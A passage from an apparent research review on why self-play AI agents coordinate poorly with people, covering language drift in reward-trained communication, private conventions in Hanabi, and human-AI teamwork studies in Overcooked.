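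Jacob and colleagues prove that in this game a listener that starts out more likely than not to read the messages as English never loses that reading. The proof covers only very simple agents, each with a single adjustable number. The relabelling argument still applies with a second task, because the listener and both speakers would score just as well if they all swapped the messages together. Training on several tasks protects a meaning the listener already has, but the listener still has to learn it from people.

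A more realistic test used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one agent, the instructor, gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and another, the executor, controls the army. Both agents first learned to imitate people, using 76,045 orders from 5,392 recorded games, and then trained to win. One executor trained with one instructor under the normal rules. Another trained with three instructors, each playing under a different set of unit strengths.

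To test for drift, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. The executor trained on one task won 48.4% of games with this instructor, down from 65.7% with its own. The executor trained on three tasks won 60.7% with the imitating instructor. Some of the first executor's drop probably came from the imitating instructor being a weaker strategist, rather than from drift.

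They also told each executor to build particular units and recorded what it built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, across all the unit names, totaled 2.98 after training on one task and 1.98 after training on three, so the extra tasks removed about a third of this drift. As with the translation experiments, no people played with the trained agents.

### Keeping reward away from the words

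Another approach is to freeze a model trained on human language and use reward only to choose what to communicate. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioning model on human captions, froze it, and had it write 20 candidate sentences for each scene. A second, much smaller network learns from reward to choose among them. In the most successful version, this network estimates how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after reading each candidate, and combines that estimate with the captioning model's probability for the sentence.

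They tested the speakers on pairs of similar scenes, collecting 400 judgements from human listeners for each speaker. One alternative was to retrain the captioning model on reward, with a penalty that grows as its word probabilities move away from the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. The table shows how often each kind of listener chose correctly.

| Speaker | Agent listener that learned with the speaker | Human listener |
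|---|---|---|
| Invented its own code, no human text | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioning model retrained on reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Learned captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model, best sentence chosen by reward | 83% | 86% |

The speaker with the invented code was nearly perfect with its partner, but people given its messages did no better than chance. Every method that used reward to change the captioning model did worse with people than the model did without any reward training. Choosing among the frozen model's sentences raised the human score from 78% to 86%, close to the 87% that people reached with human-written captions chosen to fit only one of the two scenes.

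However, this method works only if at least one of the 20 candidates is useful. The captioning model cannot see the other scene, and reward does not affect what it writes. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to work poorly with general language models, whose samples may have little to do with the task. The method also does not prevent pragmatic drift, which appeared even when the speaker chose only among human-written captions.

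Some negotiation bots separate the decision from the wording in a similar way. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, two Facebook researchers gave a bot 50 internal codes for each pile of objects. The bot learned from human dialogues to give the same code to messages that had the same effect on the rest of the conversation, even if their words differed. It first chooses a code and then writes a sentence to express it, and reinforcement learning changes only the choice of code. CICERO, the Diplomacy agent Meta published in 2022, also separated its plans from its messages.

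Reward training raised this bot's average score with people from 5.42 to 6.26 in a test of 1,415 conversations, some of which were between two people for comparison. People rated its language 3.60 out of 5, slightly below its 3.68 before that training. In tests between bots, it repeated the same message in only 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a bot trained by the 2017 method. These results are better than those of the 2017 bots, but the paper gives no agreement rates for the conversations with people, so we cannot tell whether this bot also drove partners away.

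He and colleagues did report agreement rates, which were poor. They collected 6,682 conversations in which people bargained over the price of real items listed on Craigslist. Their system turns each message into a simple label, such as "propose, price 50". One part chooses the next label, and another finds a human-written sentence that fits the label and fills in the price. Reward training changes only the choice of labels. For comparison, they also trained a bot whose reward training changed its words directly.

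After reward training to get the best price, the bot trained on words used three sentences for 81.6% of its messages. People rated its behaviour 1.7 out of 5 for how human it seemed, compared with 2.8 for the bot trained on labels and 4.3 for other people. So the separation protected the language, but people agreed to a sale with the label bot in only 22% of conversations, down from 84% before reward training.

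When the label bot completed a sale, it got its full target price, worth 1 point. Training counted a failed sale as −1, so the bot averaged about −0.56 points with people, compared with −0.11 before reward training. Like the 2017 bots, it had learned to insist on its offer because its practice partner often gave in.

He and colleagues did better with a rule they wrote by hand. A model trained on human dialogues still chose the type of move, but the bot's counter-offers were always the midpoint between the two current prices. This bot closed 75% of its sales, at better prices than the bot that only imitated people, and people rated it the most human-like of the Craigslist bots, at 3.6. The rule reflected people's expectation that the other side will make concessions too, which the bot could not learn from a simulated partner.

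## Why do Hanabi agents fail with human partners?

Researchers designed the remedies for language drift to keep words tied to their human meanings. In the card game Hanabi, the rules already fix the literal meaning of each message and forbid false ones. Agents trained by self-play still develop codes that strangers misread, because a true message can also carry a meaning that only the two partners know.

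### The rules of the game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in every colour. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

On each turn a player takes one of three actions:

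- **Hint.** The player spends one of the team's eight hint tokens, names a colour or a number, and points to every card in one partner's hand that matches it, as in "your second and fourth cards are red".
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away and the team gets a token back.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it is the next card in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

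The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, so 25 is a perfect score. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, however many cards it has played. Some researchers count the cards in the stacks anyway, which makes these teams look much better.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, and fewer with more players. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use each hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

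### How a hint comes to mean more than it says

Suppose the team has played the 1s of only some colours, and a partner tells a player "your leftmost card is a two". The hint doesn't give the colour, so the card may not be playable. But as *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) points out, most players would assume that it is, since a partner is unlikely to spend a hint token on a card that can't be played yet. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

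Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla take turns in that order, the white stack has reached 1, and nobody has played a red card. Carla holds the red 2. Anna tells her that she has a 2, and Carla may take it for the white 2 and get ready to play it. Ben can see that the card is red and would fail, so the only sensible explanation for Anna's hint is that he holds the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card. He plays it, Carla can then play her red 2, and one hint token has led to two played cards. Two players can use a version in which a hint about one card is a request to play another, whose position in the hand both know in advance.

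The finesse is difficult, but a newcomer could work it out by asking what the partner intended. Self-play can produce codes that nobody could work out, such as the colour hint mentioned earlier that marks the partner's newest card as playable. Suppose the partner's newest card is a blue 1 and they also hold a red 4. When the agent says "red", its copy plays the blue 1, but a person would probably play the red 4 and lose a life.

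Bard and colleagues looked for such codes by recording what each agent did after each type of hint. Separate runs of one learning algorithm reached similar scores with very different codes. In one run, a hint of any colour meant that the partner could probably discard its fourth card. The partner did so on its next turn in 37% to 45% of cases, compared with about 10% of all turns. In another run, the colour indicated which card the partner should play.

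### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Bard and colleagues used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms to train agents for two-player Hanabi. The best Rainbow agent averaged 20.6 points with a copy of itself after 100 million turns of practice. The best actor-critic agent averaged 22.7 after 20 billion turns. SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules, averaged 23.0 without any training.

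In one cross-play test, the ten best of 50 separately trained actor-critic agents and the best Rainbow agent played 1,000 games in every pairing. Each agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other agent.

Every agent in the test played well with itself, so a lack of skill cannot explain the failure. Incompatible conventions can explain it, but the scoring rule exaggerates their effect. A pair that plays 15 cards correctly and then loses its third life scores zero, the same as a pair that never plays a correct card. Bard and colleagues note that this rule matters little in self-play, where partners rarely misread each other, but matters considerably with unfamiliar partners.

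Some failures had another cause. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with the actor-critic agents, SmartBot always crashed. It works out what its own cards could be by assuming that its partner follows the same rules, and the learned agents made moves that those rules exclude. Simple repairs let the games finish, but the pairs still scored zero. This resembles distributional shift, although SmartBot failed in situations that its designer, rather than its training, had not covered.

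All the Rainbow agents that Bard and colleagues examined had learned nearly the same convention, in which a number hint usually meant that the newest card was playable. They would probably have done well in cross-play with one another but still have misled a human partner.

Some later agents lose far fewer points with unfamiliar partners. Off-belief learning, a training method published in 2021, produces a series of agents. Level 1 learns to interpret hints almost literally, and each higher level learns to interpret hints as the level below would give them. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) paired agents of different levels, with five training runs per level. Pairs from levels 2 to 5 averaged between 22.8 and 23.8 points, close to their scores with copies of themselves.

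Level 1 was the exception. It averaged 21.1 with a copy of itself but 19.3 with level 5. Level 5 averaged 24.2 with a copy of itself. Level 5 had learned that a colour hint means "play this card", while level 1 also gives colour hints for other reasons. When level 5 played a card immediately after a colour hint, the play failed about 1% of the time with its own copy and 13.3% of the time with level 1. We can trace the lower score to this convention, which only level 5 used.

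### Experiments with people

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best rule-based agent had averaged 15 points with human partners, and that an agent trained with Other-Play, a form of self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions, had averaged 15.8. Pairs of people on Hanab.live, an online platform, averaged 17. Compared with that human score instead of their own self-play scores, the agents fall short by only one or two points, though the comparison is rough because the people on the platform were not the people in the experiments.

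In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether people's opinions of their partners followed the scores. People played with the rule-based SmartBot and a learned Other-Play agent without being told which was which, then answered questions about teamwork, trust and how well they understood the partner. Team scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

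One explanation is that some agents don't learn human conventions. SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, while Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions without teaching the agent the human ones. A person may find an Other-Play agent's moves hard to interpret even when the team does well. A 2019 experiment by Liang and colleagues also suggests that people notice implied meaning. In it, 41% of people who played with an agent that implied more than it said took it for a human, compared with 24% for an agent that gave as much information as possible.

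But the preference for SmartBot may not be general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger experiment in which 241 people rated AI partners. They rated SmartBot and the Other-Play agent about the same, and gave some of the highest ratings to off-belief agents, which had learned without any human data. So people do not always object to a learned partner.

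### Comparing play with a literal reading

Scores and ratings cannot show how much a team relies on implied meaning. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this directly by asking how often plays should fail if players took every hint literally. For each card a person or agent played, they calculated the exact probability that it would not fit, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compared the average with what happened:

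convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Given the cards in view, the card could be any of eight: a red 2, 3, 4 or 5, a blue 2 or 5, or either of two blue 4s. Three of the eight fit, so a player who takes the hints literally expects the play to fail five times in eight. If players make such plays and rarely fail, they are getting information beyond the literal hints and the cards they can see.

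Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond the literal content of the hints, and the player uses only what the game has shown. In a simulation of two million plays that met these conditions, they measured a gap of −0.01 percentage points.

A positive gap does not prove that the partners share a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces such a gap. In one simulation with such a partner, a program that always played the card it had just received a hint about reached a gap of 15.5 points.

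The researchers applied the measure to 425 games between people on Hanab.live and to 2,040 games from a 2017 experiment that paired 228 people with three rule-based agents. The Outer agent gives hints that provide new information to the partner. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular next action from the partner. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as requests. For comparison, the researchers simulated 4,900 games between other rule-based agents.

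| Who played the card | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Person with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Person with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People took roughly the same literal risks with all three agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The 2017 experimenters chose the partner at random for each game. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full.

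The hints explain much of the difference. When people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 7.6% of the time with Full, 8.3% with Intentional and 30.8% with Outer. Yet taken literally, Outer's hints were slightly more informative, ruling out 39% of the possibilities for the partner's hand, compared with about 36% for the other two. People seem to have treated Outer's hints as requests to play a card when Outer was only describing it.

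Under the published rules, teams of a person and Outer averaged 2.9 points, while teams of a person and Intentional averaged 12.1. This is strong evidence that a mismatch of conventions can cause low scores. But Outer follows handwritten rules and was never trained by self-play, so an agent without private conventions can still fail with people if it ignores what they take for granted.

How the games ended also suggests misread hints. Of the games between people and agents, 57% ended with the loss of the third life. These mixed teams averaged 7.2 points by the published rules and 12.1 counting the cards they had stacked before losing. The simulated agents, which mostly played only cards they knew to be safe, averaged 10.7 and 11.7 on the same two measures. The mixed teams therefore built stacks about as high as the simulated agents did, but lost far more points to failed plays.

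People also risked playing cards that no hint had pointed to. On Hanab.live, 68.5% of these plays should have failed based on a literal reading of the hints, but only 22.3% did. With the three agents, 72.2% should have failed, but 84.3% did. People may have been looking for a finesse that the agent did not intend. The agents may also have already pointed out most of the playable cards, leaving worse ones.

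Comparing people's games with each other to their games with agents is less reliable than comparing the agents. The Hanab.live players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, while the typical participant in the 2017 experiment played two games. Two participants also made 53% of the human plays, although the gap barely changed when the researchers left them out. None of the three agents had learned by self-play, so we cannot tell from the results how much a private code would add to the problem.

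### Which conventions people and agents share

Fukushima and Puphal used the same measure to compare people with off-belief agents in particular situations. Over all plays, people had a gap of 26.2 points, while the agents' gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The table breaks down the difference between people and level 5 agents by situation and gives the share of plays made in each.

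| What the partner had just done | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | People: share of plays | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a colour hint about the card played | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
| Gave a number hint about the card played | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| Gave a colour hint about a different card | 0.28% | +13.7 | 2.64% | +61.3 |
| Gave a number hint about a different card | 0.19% | +10.3 | 1.33% | +41.1 |

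The most common convention in both groups is to treat a colour hint as a request to play the card. A colour hint does not reveal the card's number, so a player who took it literally and played the card at once would often fail. On that basis, Level 5 should have failed on 41.1% of these plays, but it failed on only 0.8%. It had learned the convention without being shown any human games, which fits the idea that some conventions are less arbitrary than others and that agents may rediscover them in simulation.

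Agents did not rediscover the finesse. When a partner gave a colour hint about one card and the person immediately played another that no one had hinted at, a literal reader would expect 69.6% of the plays to fail, but only 5.7% did. The level 5 off-belief learning agent rarely made such plays, and when it did, it had almost no advantage over a literal reader. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce the finesse. Each level interprets hints as the level below would have given them, so a hint about one card is unlikely to become a signal about another.

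The same pattern appears in 1,752 further games from the same platform, released with AH2AC2, a benchmark for agents that play with people. The players in both collections had learned a written system of conventions, so casual players might use the finesse much less.

It is unclear how much the missing finesse would lower a level 5 agent's score with a human partner, because this study did not pair agents with humans. Plays that follow a hint about a different card make up about 4% of human plays, or roughly one per game. An agent that misread all of these would lose some games, but its scores would hardly fall to the near-zero level that Bard and colleagues found in cross-play.

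Conventions also do not explain every low score. Level 5 averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself, while people on Hanab.live averaged 18.5, even though people had the larger gap. The human pairs already shared a rich set of conventions, so something else must explain most of their lower score. They failed on 5.3% of their plays, compared with 2.4% for level 5, and lapses of memory or attention are a likely reason. An agent that plays with people will also lose points to these mistakes, whatever conventions it knows.

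The researchers measured how much a convention contributes to the score by preventing level 5 agents from using it. When they stopped both partners from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents mostly played the same cards a turn later, so they still understood the hint but lost time. When the researchers banned playing any card known only by colour, the score fell by 5.8 points.

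They also blocked narrower conventions, defined by details such as the card's position in the hand. When they blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, since the agents could no longer replace one with another, but the pair still scored over 22. Two partners who agree on most things can manage without a few conventions, so the collapse in cross-play probably came from agents that gave the same hint conflicting meanings.

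### What a model cloned from human play keeps

Researchers often test agents with a human proxy instead of a person, which works only if the proxy has the conventions of the people it copies. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal trained one network to imitate people in 1,700 games from the AH2AC2 collection and an identical network on about as many games played by level 5 agents. If the second network kept the agents' conventions but the first did not keep the people's, the amount of data alone could not explain the first network's failure.

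The clones played poorly even when paired with copies of themselves. The human clone scored zero in every game, and the level 5 clone scored zero in 97.2% of games. Incompatible conventions cannot be the cause, because a clone and its copy share the same conventions. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a level 5 agent for 500 games and analysed only the clone's plays.

| Situation | People's gap | Human clone's gap |
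|---|---|---|
| Card played after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Card played after a number hint about a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card played, no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The human clone had learned the common convention well. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about it, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above the 56.8 of level 5 agents. But it had lost the conventions that set people apart from the agents. When it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time. The clone of level 5 kept most of the level 5 agents' pattern.

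Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to the rarity of plays of a card that no hint had pointed to. These plays make up less than 2% of the games in the training data, so the clone learned that people sometimes make them, but not when. In the case they could test, a clone trained on 20,000 level 5 games reproduced its model's conventions more closely than one trained on 1,858.

The experiment also cannot rule out that the clone failed because it mistook its partner's hints for finesses. The partner was a level 5 agent, which does not use the finesse, so even a perfect copy of a human player could have made this mistake. People in the 2017 experiment also failed more often than a literal reader would expect when they played cards without a hint, with a gap of −12.2 points. The level 5 clone did not have this problem with the same partner, but it had never learned the finesse. A fairer test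 would pair the clone with a person who uses the finesse.

The results also apply only to small clones. The human proxies in AH2AC2 were trained on 147,621 games, then refined with a form of self-play that keeps them close to human play. Fukushima and Puphal did not test these proxies, which saw far more examples of the rare plays and may have kept the finesse.

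## Why do self-play agents coordinate badly with people in Overcooked?

Self-play agents do badly with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, even though players have much less to guess than in Hanabi. Both players see the whole kitchen and send each other no messages, whereas Hanabi players cannot see their own cards and have to guess what hints mean. Carroll and colleagues, who built this version of *Overcooked*, concluded in 2019 that agents need to learn about people to work with them. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most of the failures come from situations the agents never encountered in training, and that designers could fix this without human data.

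### The kitchen and its five layouts

In Overcooked, two players move around a small grid and make onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both of them 20 points. At every step a player moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or "interacts" with whatever they are facing, for instance by taking an onion from a dispenser. Test games last 400 steps, so a team that scores 200 has served a soup every 40 steps on average.

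Serving a soup takes a long chain of correct actions, so an untrained agent rarely does it by chance. The researchers therefore also gave small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced these rewards to zero during training. They trained separate agents for each of five kitchens.

| Layout | Kitchen | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | Whether the players can avoid bumping into each other |
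| Asymmetric Advantages | One player is better placed to fetch onions, the other to deliver soup | Whether each player takes the job that suits their position |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop, with work to do in opposite corners | Whether the players can agree on a direction of travel |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone | Whether the players can divide the work |
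| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Whether the players notice that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round |

### Two clones of human players

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of Mechanical Turk workers playing together. They dropped games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, and kept 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split each layout's games into two halves and cloned a practice partner from one half and a human proxy for the tests from the other. Because the two clones came from different games, an agent could not do well in the tests just by exploiting the practice partner's oddities.

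The clones had few games to learn from, so they received each situation as 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so an added rule made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

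The researchers compared an ordinary self-play agent with three others:

- **Population agent.** It trained in a group of three agents that played with one another. From time to time, the worst of the three gave way to an altered copy of the best.
- **Imitation agent.** This was the practice clone itself, with no training for reward.
- **Clone-trained agent.** It learned by reinforcement learning with the practice clone as its partner.

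In most layouts, an agent that started training with a competent clone never learned to cook well, because the clone earned the reward for both of them. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. This was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score without the other.

### Scores with the test clone

The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with themselves but far worse with the test clone, where they struggled to match even the imitation agent. The clone-trained agent did clearly better than both.

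Carroll and colleagues estimated the best possible score with the test clone by training another agent directly with it. That agent scored lower than the self-play agents did with themselves, so part of the self-play agents' drop in score with the clone was unavoidable. But it scored well above the self-play agents when they were paired with the clone, so the clone's mistakes cannot explain the whole drop.

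In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, a team of an agent and the test clone unexpectedly outscored two copies of the agent from one of the two starting positions. The clone had taken over a role that the agents found hard to learn by trial and error.

The researchers also tested a planning program in two of the layouts. At every step it works out a nearly optimal plan for both players, makes its own first move, and plans again. It needs no training, so no situation can be unfamiliar to it. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply when it was paired with the test clone. Much of the drop seems to have come from timing, since the plans relied on a partner who always took the most efficient route, and the clone was much slower.

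The planner recovered when it knew exactly how the test clone would act. When it used the practice clone to predict the test clone, it scored much worse, because the two players got stuck in loops that could last the rest of the game. Both the planner and the clones always made the same choice in the same situation, so they could not break out. The planner therefore needed an exact model of its partner to benefit, while reinforcement learning benefited even from an imperfect one.

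### Scores with people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent, either self-play, population or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent did better than both others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person and the clone-trained agent outscored two people playing together.

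These results depend on which games we count. The researchers removed 41 games because they were broken off, the person did nothing, or the person seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With all games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), though the advantage over the population agent remained. The paper reports p < 0.01 for the overall difference between the three agents on the full data, but its test statistic, F(2, 250) = 4.10, corresponds to p ≈ 0.018. The test also seems to have treated each game as independent, although every person played several games with the same agent. This would make the results look more certain than they are.

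The advantage was smaller with people than with the test clone, probably for several reasons. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out the agents' habits during the game and adjusted to them, which the test clone cannot do. This would help self-play agents most, because their habits are the strangest. The practice clone also probably resembled the test clone more than it resembled any real person, since both imitated the same group of players in the same way. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the practice clone was a poor model of people, so an agent that trained with it learned to expect the wrong behavior.

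The agents in the simulated results also differed slightly from those that played with people. The researchers later improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but they did not repeat the study with people.

### A blocked corner

In Cramped Room, the pot is in the middle of the top wall and the serving counter is at the bottom right. Suppose a self-play agent below the pot has just picked up a soup, while a person stands in the top right corner.

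1. The agent's usual route is right, down, interact, which takes three actions.
2. It chooses "right". The person is in the way, so it turns to face them but doesn't move.
3. It could go round by choosing down, right, down, interact, where the second "down" turns it to face the serving counter. This costs only one extra action.
4. It chooses "right" again instead, and it makes no progress until the person leaves the corner.

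Carroll and colleagues saw both self-play and population agents do this. People learned to keep out of the corner.

This failure could be a clash of conventions, since two copies of an agent can settle on keeping that corner clear whenever one of them is carrying soup, a rule the person doesn't know. It could equally be a gap in training, since an agent whose partner keeps the corner clear never practices with a blocked route. Both explanations also fit other failures the researchers describe. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while people filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually expected traffic to go one way round the loop and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

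### The case that the agents lack practice

Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, so the players don't need to agree on a button.

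When the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the Bobs failed with unfamiliar Alices because each had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random played perfectly with all of the Alices. The cross-play scores alone would have suggested that the ten pairs had incompatible conventions.

The researchers suspected that Overcooked worked the same way. They had played with the 2019 agents through an online demonstration. When they put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents, including those trained with a human model, stood still in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

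To test the idea, they trained ten agents per layout by ordinary self-play and ten more by a method they call state augmentation:

1. Every agent plays some games with every other agent and with its own copy.
2. The program saves every tenth situation from these games.
3. Each agent trains by self-play as usual, but each new game starts from a randomly chosen saved situation.
4. The program repeats the process ten times, with the same total amount of practice as ordinary self-play.

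Agents never train with each other, so no two of them can develop a shared code. They only get used to the kinds of situations that strangers create. The table gives the average scores.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with its copy | Ordinary self-play: with other agents | State augmentation: with its copy | State augmentation: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
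| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the three layouts where strangers did badly together, the new starting situations raised their scores to within 6 to 23 points of the scores of ordinary self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, and no pair failed completely any longer. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the game is difficult mainly because agents must cover enough situations, and that it is unsuitable for testing cooperation with strangers.

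That is strong evidence that lack of practice causes much of the failure between agents. But Forced Coordination was the only layout where the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers closed almost completely. The gap shrank by 40% in Coordination Ring and by 58% in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, some of the augmented agents found a faster way to work, which raised their scores with copies to around 300 but did not carry over fully to other partners. Conventions may explain the remaining gap.

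The test was also easier than playing with people. The saved situations came from games among the same ten agents that later played together, so each agent had practised in the kinds of situation its test partners would create, but people create different ones. In Cramped Room, cross-play between agents did not reveal self-play's weakness with people. Self-play agents lost only 2 points when they played with each other, but in the 2019 study they did worse with people than the clone-trained agent did.

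*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of short tests for Overcooked agents, each with one obviously sensible response, such as taking over the work of a partner who stops moving. Starting training from more varied situations, such as ones taken from games between people, improved the agents' results on these tests but lowered their average reward in validation games. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%, while a planning program with handwritten rules scored between 75% and 95% on the three types of test.

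### Conventions that a partner can see

The two explanations overlap, because going clockwise round a ring is a convention, but an agent needs practice to learn how to respond to a partner coming the other way. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the gap in Coordination Ring arises because there are two equally good strategies, and an agent that has learned one cannot coordinate with a partner using the other.

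In Overcooked, an agent can usually see its partner's convention in time to adapt to it. A cook coming clockwise is visible from across the kitchen, so an agent that had practised both directions could turn round and lose only a few steps. In Hanabi, nothing on the table shows whether "red" means "play your newest card", so more practice in unusual situations would not tell the agent what a stranger meant.

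Gessler and colleagues therefore redesigned the game so that players cannot see everything they need. Players see only the tiles near them, there are several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random. A sign shows the recipe, but often only one of the cooks can see it. Serving the wrong dish can cost 20 points, so a team can finish below zero. They built three kinds of kitchen around this problem:

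- **Grounded Coordination.** One cook sees the recipe. They can press a button that shows it to the other cook, but this costs points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no such button. The cooks learn only whether each dish was correct, and have to work out a code during the game.
- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can only show it by starting to cook it.

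The table shows the scores in the simpler version of each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with its copy | Ordinary self-play: with other agents | State augmentation: with its copy | State augmentation: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Self-play agents invented signals that other agents did not understand, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. State augmentation, which adds starting situations to training, helped much less here than in the original game. The exception was Demo Cook, where the signal is an ingredient in the pot, and a partner who has seen enough situations can understand it without any agreement. In the larger versions of the three kitchens, state augmentation changed the score with other agents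 by 20 points or less. Other-Play and fictitious co-play, the population method of Strouse and colleagues, did not solve the problem either.

Some researchers have since accepted the criticism of the original game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five layouts use one ingredient and one recipe, so predicting a partner's actions is "a purely spatial problem". *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests its agents in Demo Cook.

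### Does the 2019 result still hold?

Others continue to treat conventions as the main problem in the original layouts. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten self-play agents per layout and found larger gaps than Gessler and colleagues had. In Forced Coordination, agents scored an average of 200 with copies of themselves and 10 with each other. In Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap, the averages were 253 and 187. The size of the gap evidently depends on details of training. Kang and colleagues attribute the gaps to incompatible conventions. Their remedy is to train an agent with partners that learned to avoid certain situations, but this exposes the agent to both new conventions and new situations, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

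In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents on a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens, but the agents still formed different habits. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler task, in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way coped well with new goal positions but did much worse with new partners. So varied practice does not remove conventions, although the split in Coordination Ring doesn't show that the agents would fail together, since one could still give way to the other.

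Both sides agree that ordinary self-play agents coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners in several of these kitchens, and the 2019 study is still good evidence that this includes human partners. The study also gives moderate evidence that training with a model that imitates human play helps, but the resulting agents do better than self-play agents with real people only when the uncooperative games are excluded.

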